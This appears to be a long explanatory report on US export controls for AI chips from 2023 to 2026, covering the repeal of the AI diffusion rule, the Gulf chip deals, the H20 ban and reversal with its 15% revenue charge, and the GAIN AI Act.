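In 2023 the Biden administration extended licence requirements to the Persian Gulf and Central Asia, partly out of concern about diversion to China, and smuggling then turned up in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) compared this to whack-a-mole and predicted that new controls on Malaysia and Thailand would move the smugglers again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. In November 2026 BIS imposed licence requirements on Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. This fits the prediction rather well, although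 it reflects an official judgement about risk, not a count of smuggled chips. Such counts are very uncertain, and the Center for a New American Security put the total for 2024 somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

It is less clear whether the diffusion rule would have stopped the leaks. A smuggler could have set up many small companies and ordered up to 1,700 H100s a year for each without a licence. BIS had anticipated this by counting together all chips that belonged to the same ultimate parent, so the smuggler would have had to hide the common ownership, as smugglers often do. Thirty undetected companies could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's entire cap for three years. Carnegie therefore proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 chips and doubling it annually for three years as chips improved.

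The rule also did little to restrict the renting of computing power. BIS restricted the training of the most advanced models on approved operators' chips but let those operators sell computing power for inference. A Chinese company with no military connection could have run its trained models on American chips in Malaysia.

Limited supply weakened the argument about Huawei. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, put China's best chip four years behind the American one and China's total computing capacity at about a tenth of the American level. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimated that Huawei could not meet demand at home, and that every chip it exported was one that a Chinese lab did without. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew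 the statement a day later. The planned deployment was far smaller than the 50,000 H100s that Malaysia could have had under the cap.

Microsoft's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns buyers' confidence in their supplier, which does not depend on what Huawei can ship in a given year. A government planning data centres for 2030 may reasonably prefer a supplier that won't limit its purchases, and once its engineers have built their software around Huawei's chips, they will be reluctant to switch back. This is untested because the caps never took effect.

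The caps would also have affected countries very unequally. Carnegie thought that 50,000 chips would cover most commercial use in most countries but that India would probably reach the limit quickly. The Gulf states, which had ambitious plans and plenty of money, were in a similar position. Any push towards Huawei would have been strongest in those few places, and BIS had offered them a way to get more chips through government agreements. The case for capping Poland, Portugal and Switzerland was weak from the start. Carnegie saw little risk of smuggling there, expected the caps to do serious diplomatic harm, and wanted the whole European Union in the favoured group.

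### May 2025: the repeal and the Gulf deals

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) largely repeated the industry's case. It claimed that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to repeal it formally and issue a replacement, without saying when.

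BIS published three guidance documents on the same day, listed by the law firm Akin in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The best known dealt with Huawei. BIS believed that Chinese companies had probably designed or made the Ascend chips with American technology and without the necessary licence, and American rules forbid dealing in such goods. Companies that used the chips risked fines, loss of export privileges and even imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS at first wrote that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US rules, then within days softened this to a warning about risks. The administration had accepted the argument that caps would help Huawei, but by threatening Huawei's customers with prosecution it also departed from the free competition that the chip companies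 had talked about.

A second document gave exporters advice on spotting buyers who might divert chips. BIS described the third, on Chinese AI models, as a warning about what could happen if companies let Chinese developers use American chips for training and inference. But FDD read part of the guidance as allowing Americans to help train Chinese models, help that the Biden administration had restricted.

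President Trump was in Saudi Arabia when BIS made the announcement, and he went on to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates that week. Smith and Burack valued the chip sales he announced on the trip at tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, with 18,000 Blackwell chips as a first instalment. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati technology company G42 and the rest for American companies building there.

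The diffusion rule would have prevented this on anything close to that scale. Even if each chip had been only as powerful as an H100, 500,000 of them would have been ten times the Emirates' three-year cap. The American companies had a separate allowance, but it let them put only 7% of their total computing power in any one country, so they would have needed about 5.7 million such chips worldwide to put 400,000 in the Emirates.

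Repealing the rule removed the ceiling on chip exports to the Gulf states, so the number became a matter for negotiation. The Gulf states still needed licences, as they had since 2023. Carnegie had warned the week before the repeal that Washington might give away a strategic technology for minor concessions if it bargained country by country, and that the departments involved had little capacity for such talks. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42.

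Heritage's concern was G42. Smith and Burack wrote that it had deep ties to Huawei and to the Chinese genetics company BGI, both on US blacklists, and that its chief executive had served as executive director of a Chinese subsidiary that the State Department fined for breaking export rules. They asked for strict security conditions on the sales and for Congress to require location checks on exported chips, but did not ask the president to cancel the sales.

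The first large approvals were smaller than the headlines suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 2.1 billion TPP, subject to security and reporting conditions. This was more than the diffusion rule would have allowed an approved national operator at the end of 2025, but the rule would have allowed that much by the following spring.

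### Eighteen months without a replacement

On 26 February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft replacement to other agencies for review. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as the Biden rule had at the start. It would also have made foreign companies invest in return for chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department said it would not go back to the diffusion framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" in a statement carried by The Edge Singapore. On 13 March it withdrew the draft without giving a reason. Three days later it invited American companies to propose packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's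 New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described this export programme as one half of a dual-track policy, the other half being tighter review of chips.

For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into its new worldwide licence, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it became unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

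BIS settled the matter only on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms might have bought Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap, but noted that Trump officials denied there had been one. Any gap must have been shorter than that, because less than 17 months had passed since BIS published the diffusion rule, and little more than a year since it stopped enforcing it. But if any exporter did read the rules as allowing such sales, the repeal briefly opened a route that both administrations had been trying to close.

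On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the diffusion rule, noting that it had never been enforced, and partly replaced it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Tom's Hardware headline had fairly accurately called the coming rule a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". BIS dropped the licences for model weights, put no cap on any country and no longer sorted the whole middle group by a single formula. It added licences for the five countries it considered at higher risk of diversion, and it threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Unusually, BIS disclosed in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

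The Trump rule is stricter than the Biden rule on remote access. A company now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese customers with significant computing power. Morrison Foerster gave the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule covers both training and running models, but exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. BIS will judge applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

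A Malaysian company that wanted 10,000 chips would have faced a cap in January 2025. For the next year and a half, it could have bought them without a licence. It now needs a licence again, but with no cap, while an American cloud company building in Malaysia is exempt if the seller files reports.

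## The H20 chip: banned, then allowed

While officials were deciding how many chips Malaysia could buy, Nvidia was selling the H20 to China without a licence because the chip fell just under the 2023 thresholds. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that these orders came to 1.3 million chips, more than all the H20s then in China.

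The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them. In August it asked for 15% of the revenue. By then, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

### April: a licence requirement by letter

The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one Chinese data centre would count as a supercomputer, a use that requires a licence even for chips below the thresholds. The three buyers would have had to spread their order over some 500 sites to stay legal, which would make little sense for AI because the chips work best together. The institute also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule by training a large model on H20s. Training it within the legal limit would have taken at least four months. Tencent hadn't disclosed the training time, so this was an inference, though a reasonable one.

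In advice published on 15 April 2025, the institute recommended that BIS send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular sale needs a licence and takes effect without a new regulation. Four days earlier, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the Commerce Department to act before Nvidia could fill the rush orders.

Both documents came too late to have caused the government's decision. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that the government had told it on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence, and on 14 April that this requirement would last indefinitely. However, the government and the institute both cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

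The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. BIS was therefore controlling chips by memory bandwidth nine months before its published policy set a limit. The Commerce Department confirmed that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the same quarter (Nvidia 2025).

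### July: chips for magnets

China had answered American tariffs that April by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that car and weapons makers need. The two governments spent the early summer negotiating in Geneva and London. On 12 June Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in the talks. Kessler denied it and said BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy.

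A month later Nvidia announced the government had assured it that H20 licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip".

Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, quoted all three officials in a letter to Lutnick on 27 July, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They argued that the administration had traded away security if the H20 did help the Chinese military, and had hurt a major American company for the sake of a tariff negotiation if it didn't. They also cited a New York Times report that President Trump had made the decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which suggested to them that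 he had not consulted the departments that normally review licences.

Meeks and Krishnamoorthi thought Kessler's testimony was false. But his testimony and Bessent's statement could both be true, because BIS may have imposed the control for security reasons in April and the negotiators may have traded it away later. This explanation doesn't help the administration much, since it would mean the negotiators gave up a control BIS thought the country needed.

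Carson was also in an awkward position. In his April letter he had offered the administration the H20 restriction as leverage, and Bessent described using it that way. By the end of July Carson was insisting, in a letter he signed, that the H20 was a matter of national security, not trade.

Some people defended the bargain. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that favours open markets, accepted in *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* that access to rare earths could bring security benefits that outweighed the added risk from H20 sales. It considered this exactly the kind of trade-off a president should weigh. The argument is stronger than critics of the deal usually admit, because American arms makers need rare-earth magnets. But if China can get an export control lifted by withholding one mineral, it has a reason to withhold another. The Democrats added that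 allies would hesitate to adopt American controls that Washington might later trade away.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raised the more practical concern that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market all help Chinese developers manage without licensed chips. If so, Washington has less to offer in each negotiation.

### An old chip or a good one?

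David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, defended the reversal on television on 15 July. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and opposed selling China the best American ones (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He also argued that the sales would take business from Huawei (Bloomberg 2025, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*). Two weeks later, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, defended the sales on similar grounds, saying they would keep China from speeding up work on its own chips (Pan 2025, *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*).

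Sacks denied that this made him soft on Beijing. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said that October, in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

Sacks was comparing the H20 with Nvidia's newest chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, thought the right comparison was with what Chinese companies could produce in large numbers. He made that comparison in a letter of 18 July, summarised in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip, the 910C, reached about 60% of the H100's speed at inference, while the H20 reached about 120%. On those figures the H20 was about twice as fast at inference as anything Huawei sold, which contradicts Bessent's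 claim that Huawei already had an equivalent.

Moolenaar proposed a "floating technical benchmark" just above the level of China's own chips, so that the limit would rise as Chinese industry improved. Under the plan in his second letter, dated 25 August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), the intelligence agencies would assess each year the best chip that China could make at commercial scale. BIS would then allow sales of chips that were only marginally better in processing power, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. It would also keep China's total computing power, including both imported and domestic chips, at or below 10% of the American total. Chinese customers who rented American chips through the cloud would face the same technical limit.

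A 10% cap might not have been very tight. Moolenaar cited estimates that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025 and that Huawei could make up to 200,000. If every chip counted equally, the cap would have been 1.4 million chips, leaving room for 1.2 million imports, nearly as many as the Chinese companies had ordered that spring. This is only a rough guide, because a proper calculation would weight chips by power and include those already installed, but it suggests that the benchmark for individual chips would have restricted sales more than the cap.

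The benchmark would have stayed low for some time. In June 2026 David Feith, by then at the Hudson Institute, told Congress that Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

Moolenaar agreed with Sacks that it was useful to keep Chinese companies on American hardware. American Compass did not.

### The letter of 28 July

On 28 July, twenty researchers, investors and former officials asked Lutnick to keep the ban, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The signatories can be grouped by employer and career, although several listed only a former government post.

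| Group | Signatories, with the organisations they named |
|---|---|
| Safety groups | Brad Carson (Americans for Responsible Innovation) |
| Economic nationalists | Oren Cass (American Compass); Julius Krein (the journal *American Affairs*) |
| Supporters of both faster innovation and tighter controls | Tim Fist (Institute for Progress); Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation) |
| China and security specialists | Matt Pottinger; David Feith; Liza Tobin (Center for a New American Security); Mark Montgomery and Craig Singleton (Foundation for Defense of Democracies); Michael Sobolik (Hudson Institute); Peter Mattis; James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting); Stewart Baker; Kyle Bass (Hayman Capital) |
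| Other former officials | Diana Banks Thompson; Morgan Plummer; Satya Thallam; Lloyd Thrall |
| Technology policy think tank | Michael Brown (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) |

Half of the signatories were China or security specialists. The group made arguments typical of such specialists and did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

They began with the H20's strength at inference, citing the Institute for Progress's comparison with the H100, which holds only for some workloads. They predicted that China would build its next generation of leading models on the H20. By contrast, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, wrote in *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move* (2025) that the H20 was well behind the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips in memory and processing, but China couldn't buy those chips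 either.

Castro also noted that, by recent estimates, Chinese data centres were using only about 30% of their computing capacity, a point the signatories didn't answer. If China had that much to spare, a ban would achieve little. But the companies that ordered $16 billion of H20s evidently thought they needed more, so much of the idle capacity was probably in the wrong places or made up of unsuitable chips. DeepSeek's chief executive had also said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

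The signatories' second concern was supply, because the H20 uses some of the same components and factory capacity as the chips that American companies were waiting for. This concern became the basis of the GAIN AI Act.

They wrote that they "fully expect" the Chinese army to use the H20 and the models that run on it, based on China's policy of military-civil fusion and a US official's claim that DeepSeek had willingly helped the military and intelligence services. Two weeks later, Pottinger and Tobin gave more specific evidence in The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025), citing procurement records in which the Chinese army tried to buy Nvidia chips for weapons, including robotic dogs. These records are good evidence of what the army wants but weaker evidence for a limit on a million chips, because an army that needs a few hundred for robotic dogs can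 probably get them from smugglers. The limit matters more if, as the signatories also argued, the army depends on large commercial models.

Finally, they warned that the reversal would weaken export controls elsewhere. Allies would be confused, Beijing would ask for more, and some of the 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips might do the same. This warning has proved largely right. By 11 August, when Pottinger and Tobin wrote their article, Chinese officials were reportedly asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which China needs for its own AI chips. On the same day, Trump said he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. In December he approved sales of the H200 to China.

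Carson and Cass issued statements with the letter, which MacKenzie published for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson said chips were the bottleneck for China's AI. Cass was mainly angry at American companies. He said they had handed technology to China for years in the hope of a lasting place in its market, and China had discarded them once it had its own version. He expected the H20 sales to raise multinational companies' share prices at the nation's expense, an argument few free-market conservatives would make in those terms.

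Brown's signature did not reflect ITIF's position. Twelve days earlier, ITIF (2025) had posted Castro's description of the reversal as "a welcome course correction". Brown's career explains his view of the H20 better than his ITIF affiliation does. According to ITIF's *Michael Brown*, he is a partner at the investment firm Shield Capital and ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military. He also co-wrote a Pentagon study of Chinese money in American start-ups that helped bring about a stricter law on foreign investment.

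Five Senate Democrats, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, sent a separate letter at about the same time. They complained that the administration had not consulted Congress and was treating technological advantages as trade concessions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*.

Neither letter changed the policy.

### August: 15% of the revenue

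Huang met Trump again in early August. Trump said on 11 August that Huang had asked for permission to sell the H20, and that he had replied that Nvidia should pay the country something in return. Trump asked for 20% of the revenue and they settled on 15%. The Tax Policy Center dates the agreement to 6 August and the licences to 8 August. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308. Some BIS employees, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news, an official told Export Compliance Daily (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025).

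Nvidia expected about $15 billion from China in the second half of 2025, according to Castro, so the government's share would have been about $2.25 billion.

People who had opposed the sales also opposed the payment. Krishnamoorthi said that if the chips were dangerous, the government should prohibit the sales rather than profit from them. Moolenaar disliked the precedent of the government earning money by licensing technology to China. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, warned that agencies that want the money have a reason to issue licences they should refuse. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, argued that officials should base licences on security analysis alone.

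The free-market right was more divided, because much of it wanted Nvidia to sell. Stephen Moore complained in a Fox News article that years of controls had crushed Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China while the American lead in AI almost vanished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, thought the controls were giving Chinese chipmakers a captive market, sheltered from American competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* Jessica Melugin of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, who wrote that article, worried about whether the payment was legal.

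The American Action Forum had no great objection to selling the H20 "in isolation", and it preferred flexible controls to fixed categories. It objected to Nvidia paying for permission to sell, because this made it impossible to tell whether the April ban had ever been about security. Either the administration had exaggerated the danger, or it was ignoring a real one for money. The forum feared that Congress would then discount the next warning, even if it was justified, and it advised lawmakers to be careful about giving the White House more power.

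The Cato Institute called the payment crony capitalism and compared it with the government's "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the president a veto over some of the company's decisions. It also pointed out that nobody in the administration had explained what had happened to the supercomputer risk. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, repeated the charge of cronyism when Trump asked in December for 25% of H200 sales.

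Hardly anyone outside the administration defended both the sales and the payment. Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies, but analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw it as a one-off product of the trade talks with China. One of them, Ray Wang of the Futurum Group, thought the 15% was an afterthought, added to raise some revenue.

### Whether the government can charge for a licence

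The 2018 law that gave BIS its powers also forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Thea Kendler, who oversaw licensing at BIS under Biden, thought this made the legal authority for the payments murky even if they were side deals outside the licensing process. The government's best defence is probably that they were side deals, and a BIS official gave this some support by saying that the licences did not make payment a condition. But Trump had publicly described the payment as the price of the release.

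The payments also face a constitutional obstacle. The Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State," and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports under that clause. The government can still charge a user fee for a service, such as docking at a port it runs. A law professor at Case Western Reserve University told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't see how the chip payments could count as one. BIS does roughly the same work on a licence however much Nvidia earns from it, but Nvidia's payment would rise in proportion to its revenue.

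The constitutional argument may not apply to the H20. If Nvidia ships the chip to China directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it may never be exported from an American state. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* and the Cato Institute both acknowledged this and relied instead on the ban on licence fees.

For the H200, the administration instead structured its 25% charge as an import tariff. It required the chips to come to the United States for testing before they went to China, and it imposed the tariff in January 2026, exempting nearly every domestic use. Because the money is collected under trade law and not paid to BIS, the government may be better able to defend the charge against the ban on licence fees. But the chips now leave for China from the United States, which strengthens the constitutional objection.

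Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argued that both charges were unlawful and that the tariff was the same fee, collected at customs instead of through licensing. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, was more cautious. It found no court decision on what the fee ban means, and noted that a tariff on imports might be upheld if some of the chips stayed in the country.

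A court may never rule on the charge. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it could lose the licences along with the charge. Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, looked for other plaintiffs. Cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers could lose business, and American AI companies would face better-equipped Chinese competitors. States such as California could argue that the charge lowers Nvidia's taxable income. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked to see company records, not to cancel the arrangement.

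### Beijing discourages the buyers

On 31 July, before Trump and Huang had agreed on a price, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the H20 or switch it off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors. Pottinger and Tobin suspected the real aim was to make Nvidia reveal technology that Chinese chipmakers could copy.

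Chinese officials also sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In late August Nvidia reported that it held licences but had shipped nothing under them. It also disclosed that US officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Capital Brief.

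In September the Cyberspace Administration went further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this chip, like the H20, to fit under the American limits. The Financial Times at first referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In November China reportedly banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Global Trade Alert (2025).

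The fight over the H20 therefore ended with few sales. By December, BIS had approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress. Beijing's conduct fits both the security conservatives' view that China will build its own industry whatever Washington sells and Cato's view that the American bans had already pushed Beijing in that direction.

It was harder to fit with Sacks's plan, because American chips can't take business from Huawei if Beijing won't let companies buy them. In December, days after Trump had allowed sales of the much stronger H200, Sacks seemed to see the problem. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

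## The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

The group that wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July 2025 complained, among other things, that making H20s for China took up factory capacity American companies were waiting for. Five weeks later Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican close to President Trump, based a bill on that complaint. His Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, joined him as a sponsor. The measure's inclusion in the Senate's defence bill surprised much of Washington's tech world, according to Punchbowl News' *Inside the Hill's chips clashes*.

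The Senate passed it in October 2025. Negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final defence bill in December.

### One order, step by step

Banks introduced the measure as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 6 November, and that text is the most exact version. Suppose Nvidia had wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company under its terms.

The H20 is below all the bill's thresholds for processing power and density, but the bill also covered data-centre chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, and the H20's is 4,000. Nvidia would therefore have needed a licence, and would have had to look for American buyers before applying for one.

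Nvidia would have had to publish a notice that the chips were for sale and wait at least 15 business days. The notice would not have had to name the Chinese customer or the price. If an American start-up had asked for 2,000 of the chips, Nvidia would have had to serve it first, provided the start-up took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. If several American companies had wanted the same chips, Nvidia would have chosen among them, because the bill gave officials no power to do so.

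To sell the other 8,000 to China, Nvidia would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the H20 or for a comparable chip with a substantially similar production process or supply. It would also have had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production for American buyers in the next 12 months, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certificate. With the certificate, Nvidia would have reached the ordinary licence review up to six weeks after it started, and BIS could still have refused the licence.

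Most sales would have depended on the backlog test. One documented order was enough for a backlog if Nvidia couldn't fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. If BIS had counted Blackwell chips as comparable to the H20, a single late Blackwell delivery to a company in Ohio could have held up all 8,000. But if a year's wait was standard in the industry, an order that had waited eleven months would not have counted as a backlog. The bill required BIS to write guidance on how to judge backlogs, so the agency could have made the test strict or almost meaningless.

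### Three versions in three months

The September text, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3714* (2025), required a licence to export advanced chips to any country outside listed groups of mostly allied countries, not only to China. A Malaysian company that had been able to buy H100s freely since the repeal of the diffusion rule would have needed a licence again. The right of first refusal was narrower. It applied to sales to countries under a US arms embargo and to any country that US intelligence believed was hosting, or intended to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence base.

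By November the sponsors had met many of the industry's objections.

| | September amendment | November Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that need a licence | Anywhere outside the listed groups of countries | Buyers based in, or owned from, an embargoed country, Hong Kong or Macau |
| What the seller must disclose | Price and quantity of the planned sale | That the chips are available; no prices, customers or contract terms |
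| Meaning of "backlog" | Left to BIS | A documented order the seller can't fill in a standard time |
| How far ahead the seller must look | No period given | 12 months, counting what it has told investors |
| Chips not meant for data centres | No exemption | Exempt |
| Chips a company makes only for its own use | No exemption | Exempt from the certificate |
| American companies' own data centres abroad | No special treatment | "Trusted" companies need no licence outside countries of concern |
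| Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more | BIS should refuse licences | No statement |

The change in the last row was a loss for security conservatives. The September sentence on powerful chips was a nonbinding "sense of Congress", but it was the only part of the text that opposed sales whether or not Americans wanted the chips. Without it, the November bill contained no general objection to selling China an H200.

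John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the U.S. House's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October. It had almost the same requirements but did not protect prices and contract terms from disclosure.

The last version of the act may have been quite different. Miller (2025), in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, described a provision that would have required the Commerce Department to give 30 days' notice before approving any sale of high-end AI chips to China, and would have let Congress block the sale. Miller, the author of *Chip War*, said Congress had nearly included this in the defence bill. Bloomberg's reporters were still describing the priority for American buyers in early December, so it is unclear how far the negotiators had moved. The change would have mattered a good deal, because a chipmaker with spare stock could comply with a rule giving American buyers priority,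 but Congress could still have blocked its sales under the provision Miller described. Congress took up the idea again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### Two letters

On 9 September, Brad Carson and Oren Cass asked Senate leaders in a joint letter to keep the measure in the defence bill (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, and Cass founded American Compass, the main economic nationalist think tank. They called the measure "America First", "pro-innovation" and "market-based", and did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

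They argued that every shipment to China would make another buyer wait longer, because supply was limited. Chipmakers were short of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and some analysts expected the shortage to last through 2028. In late 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead. The H20 and the Blackwell variants that Nvidia was planning for China needed the same memory, substrates and packaging lines as chips for other buyers. Carson and Cass also cited reports that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months as evidence that Chinese buyers were already competing for the same hardware.

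They also answered Nvidia's claim that there was no shortage. If chips were plentiful, they argued, Nvidia could fill its American orders and then sell to China as before, so the law would barely burden it. This is only partly right, because even with ample stock Nvidia would have had to advertise each sale, wait for weeks and risk penalties for misrepresentation if officials later disputed its certificate.

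The bill would have allowed H20 sales to China once American customers had enough chips, but a security conservative who thinks the Chinese army will use H20s would still have no reason to approve the sales. The supply argument therefore suits Cass much better than Matt Pottinger, who had warned in August that the H20 would help China's military.

Pottinger supported the bill anyway. He signed a second letter, to congressional leaders, the week Trump met President Xi Jinping for trade talks that touched on chip sales. MacKenzie, in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, listed six of the signatories: Pottinger, Cass, Carson, David Feith, Stewart Baker and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official. All but McGuire had signed the July letter against H20 sales. They probably backed the bill because they expected the shortage to last, in which case a rule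 putting American buyers first would work much like a ban.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund took the same position. Its policy lead, Brian McGrail, described the bill as essentially "America First, for AI" in an interview for Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon changed sides

Hardly any large company had publicly backed the earlier rounds of controls, and Microsoft had campaigned against the diffusion rule. But in mid-November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the GAIN AI Act and that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Anthropic also backed it. Meta and Google took no position, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*.

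Priority in the queue for chips, the obvious benefit, may have mattered least. On 29 October Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had been short of space and power in recent years, not chips. The next day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might move to chips later. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cited both remarks in arguing against the bill.

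The exemption for "trusted" companies was probably worth more. With that status, Microsoft could have filled its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates with Blackwell chips without a licence. It would have had to meet security standards, undergo yearly audits or attestations, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10% and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The diffusion rule had offered American cloud companies a similar status, but let them place no more than 7% of their computing power in most individual countries. The GAIN AI Act had no such limit. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* reported that Amazon and Microsoft had liked the changes to the bill.

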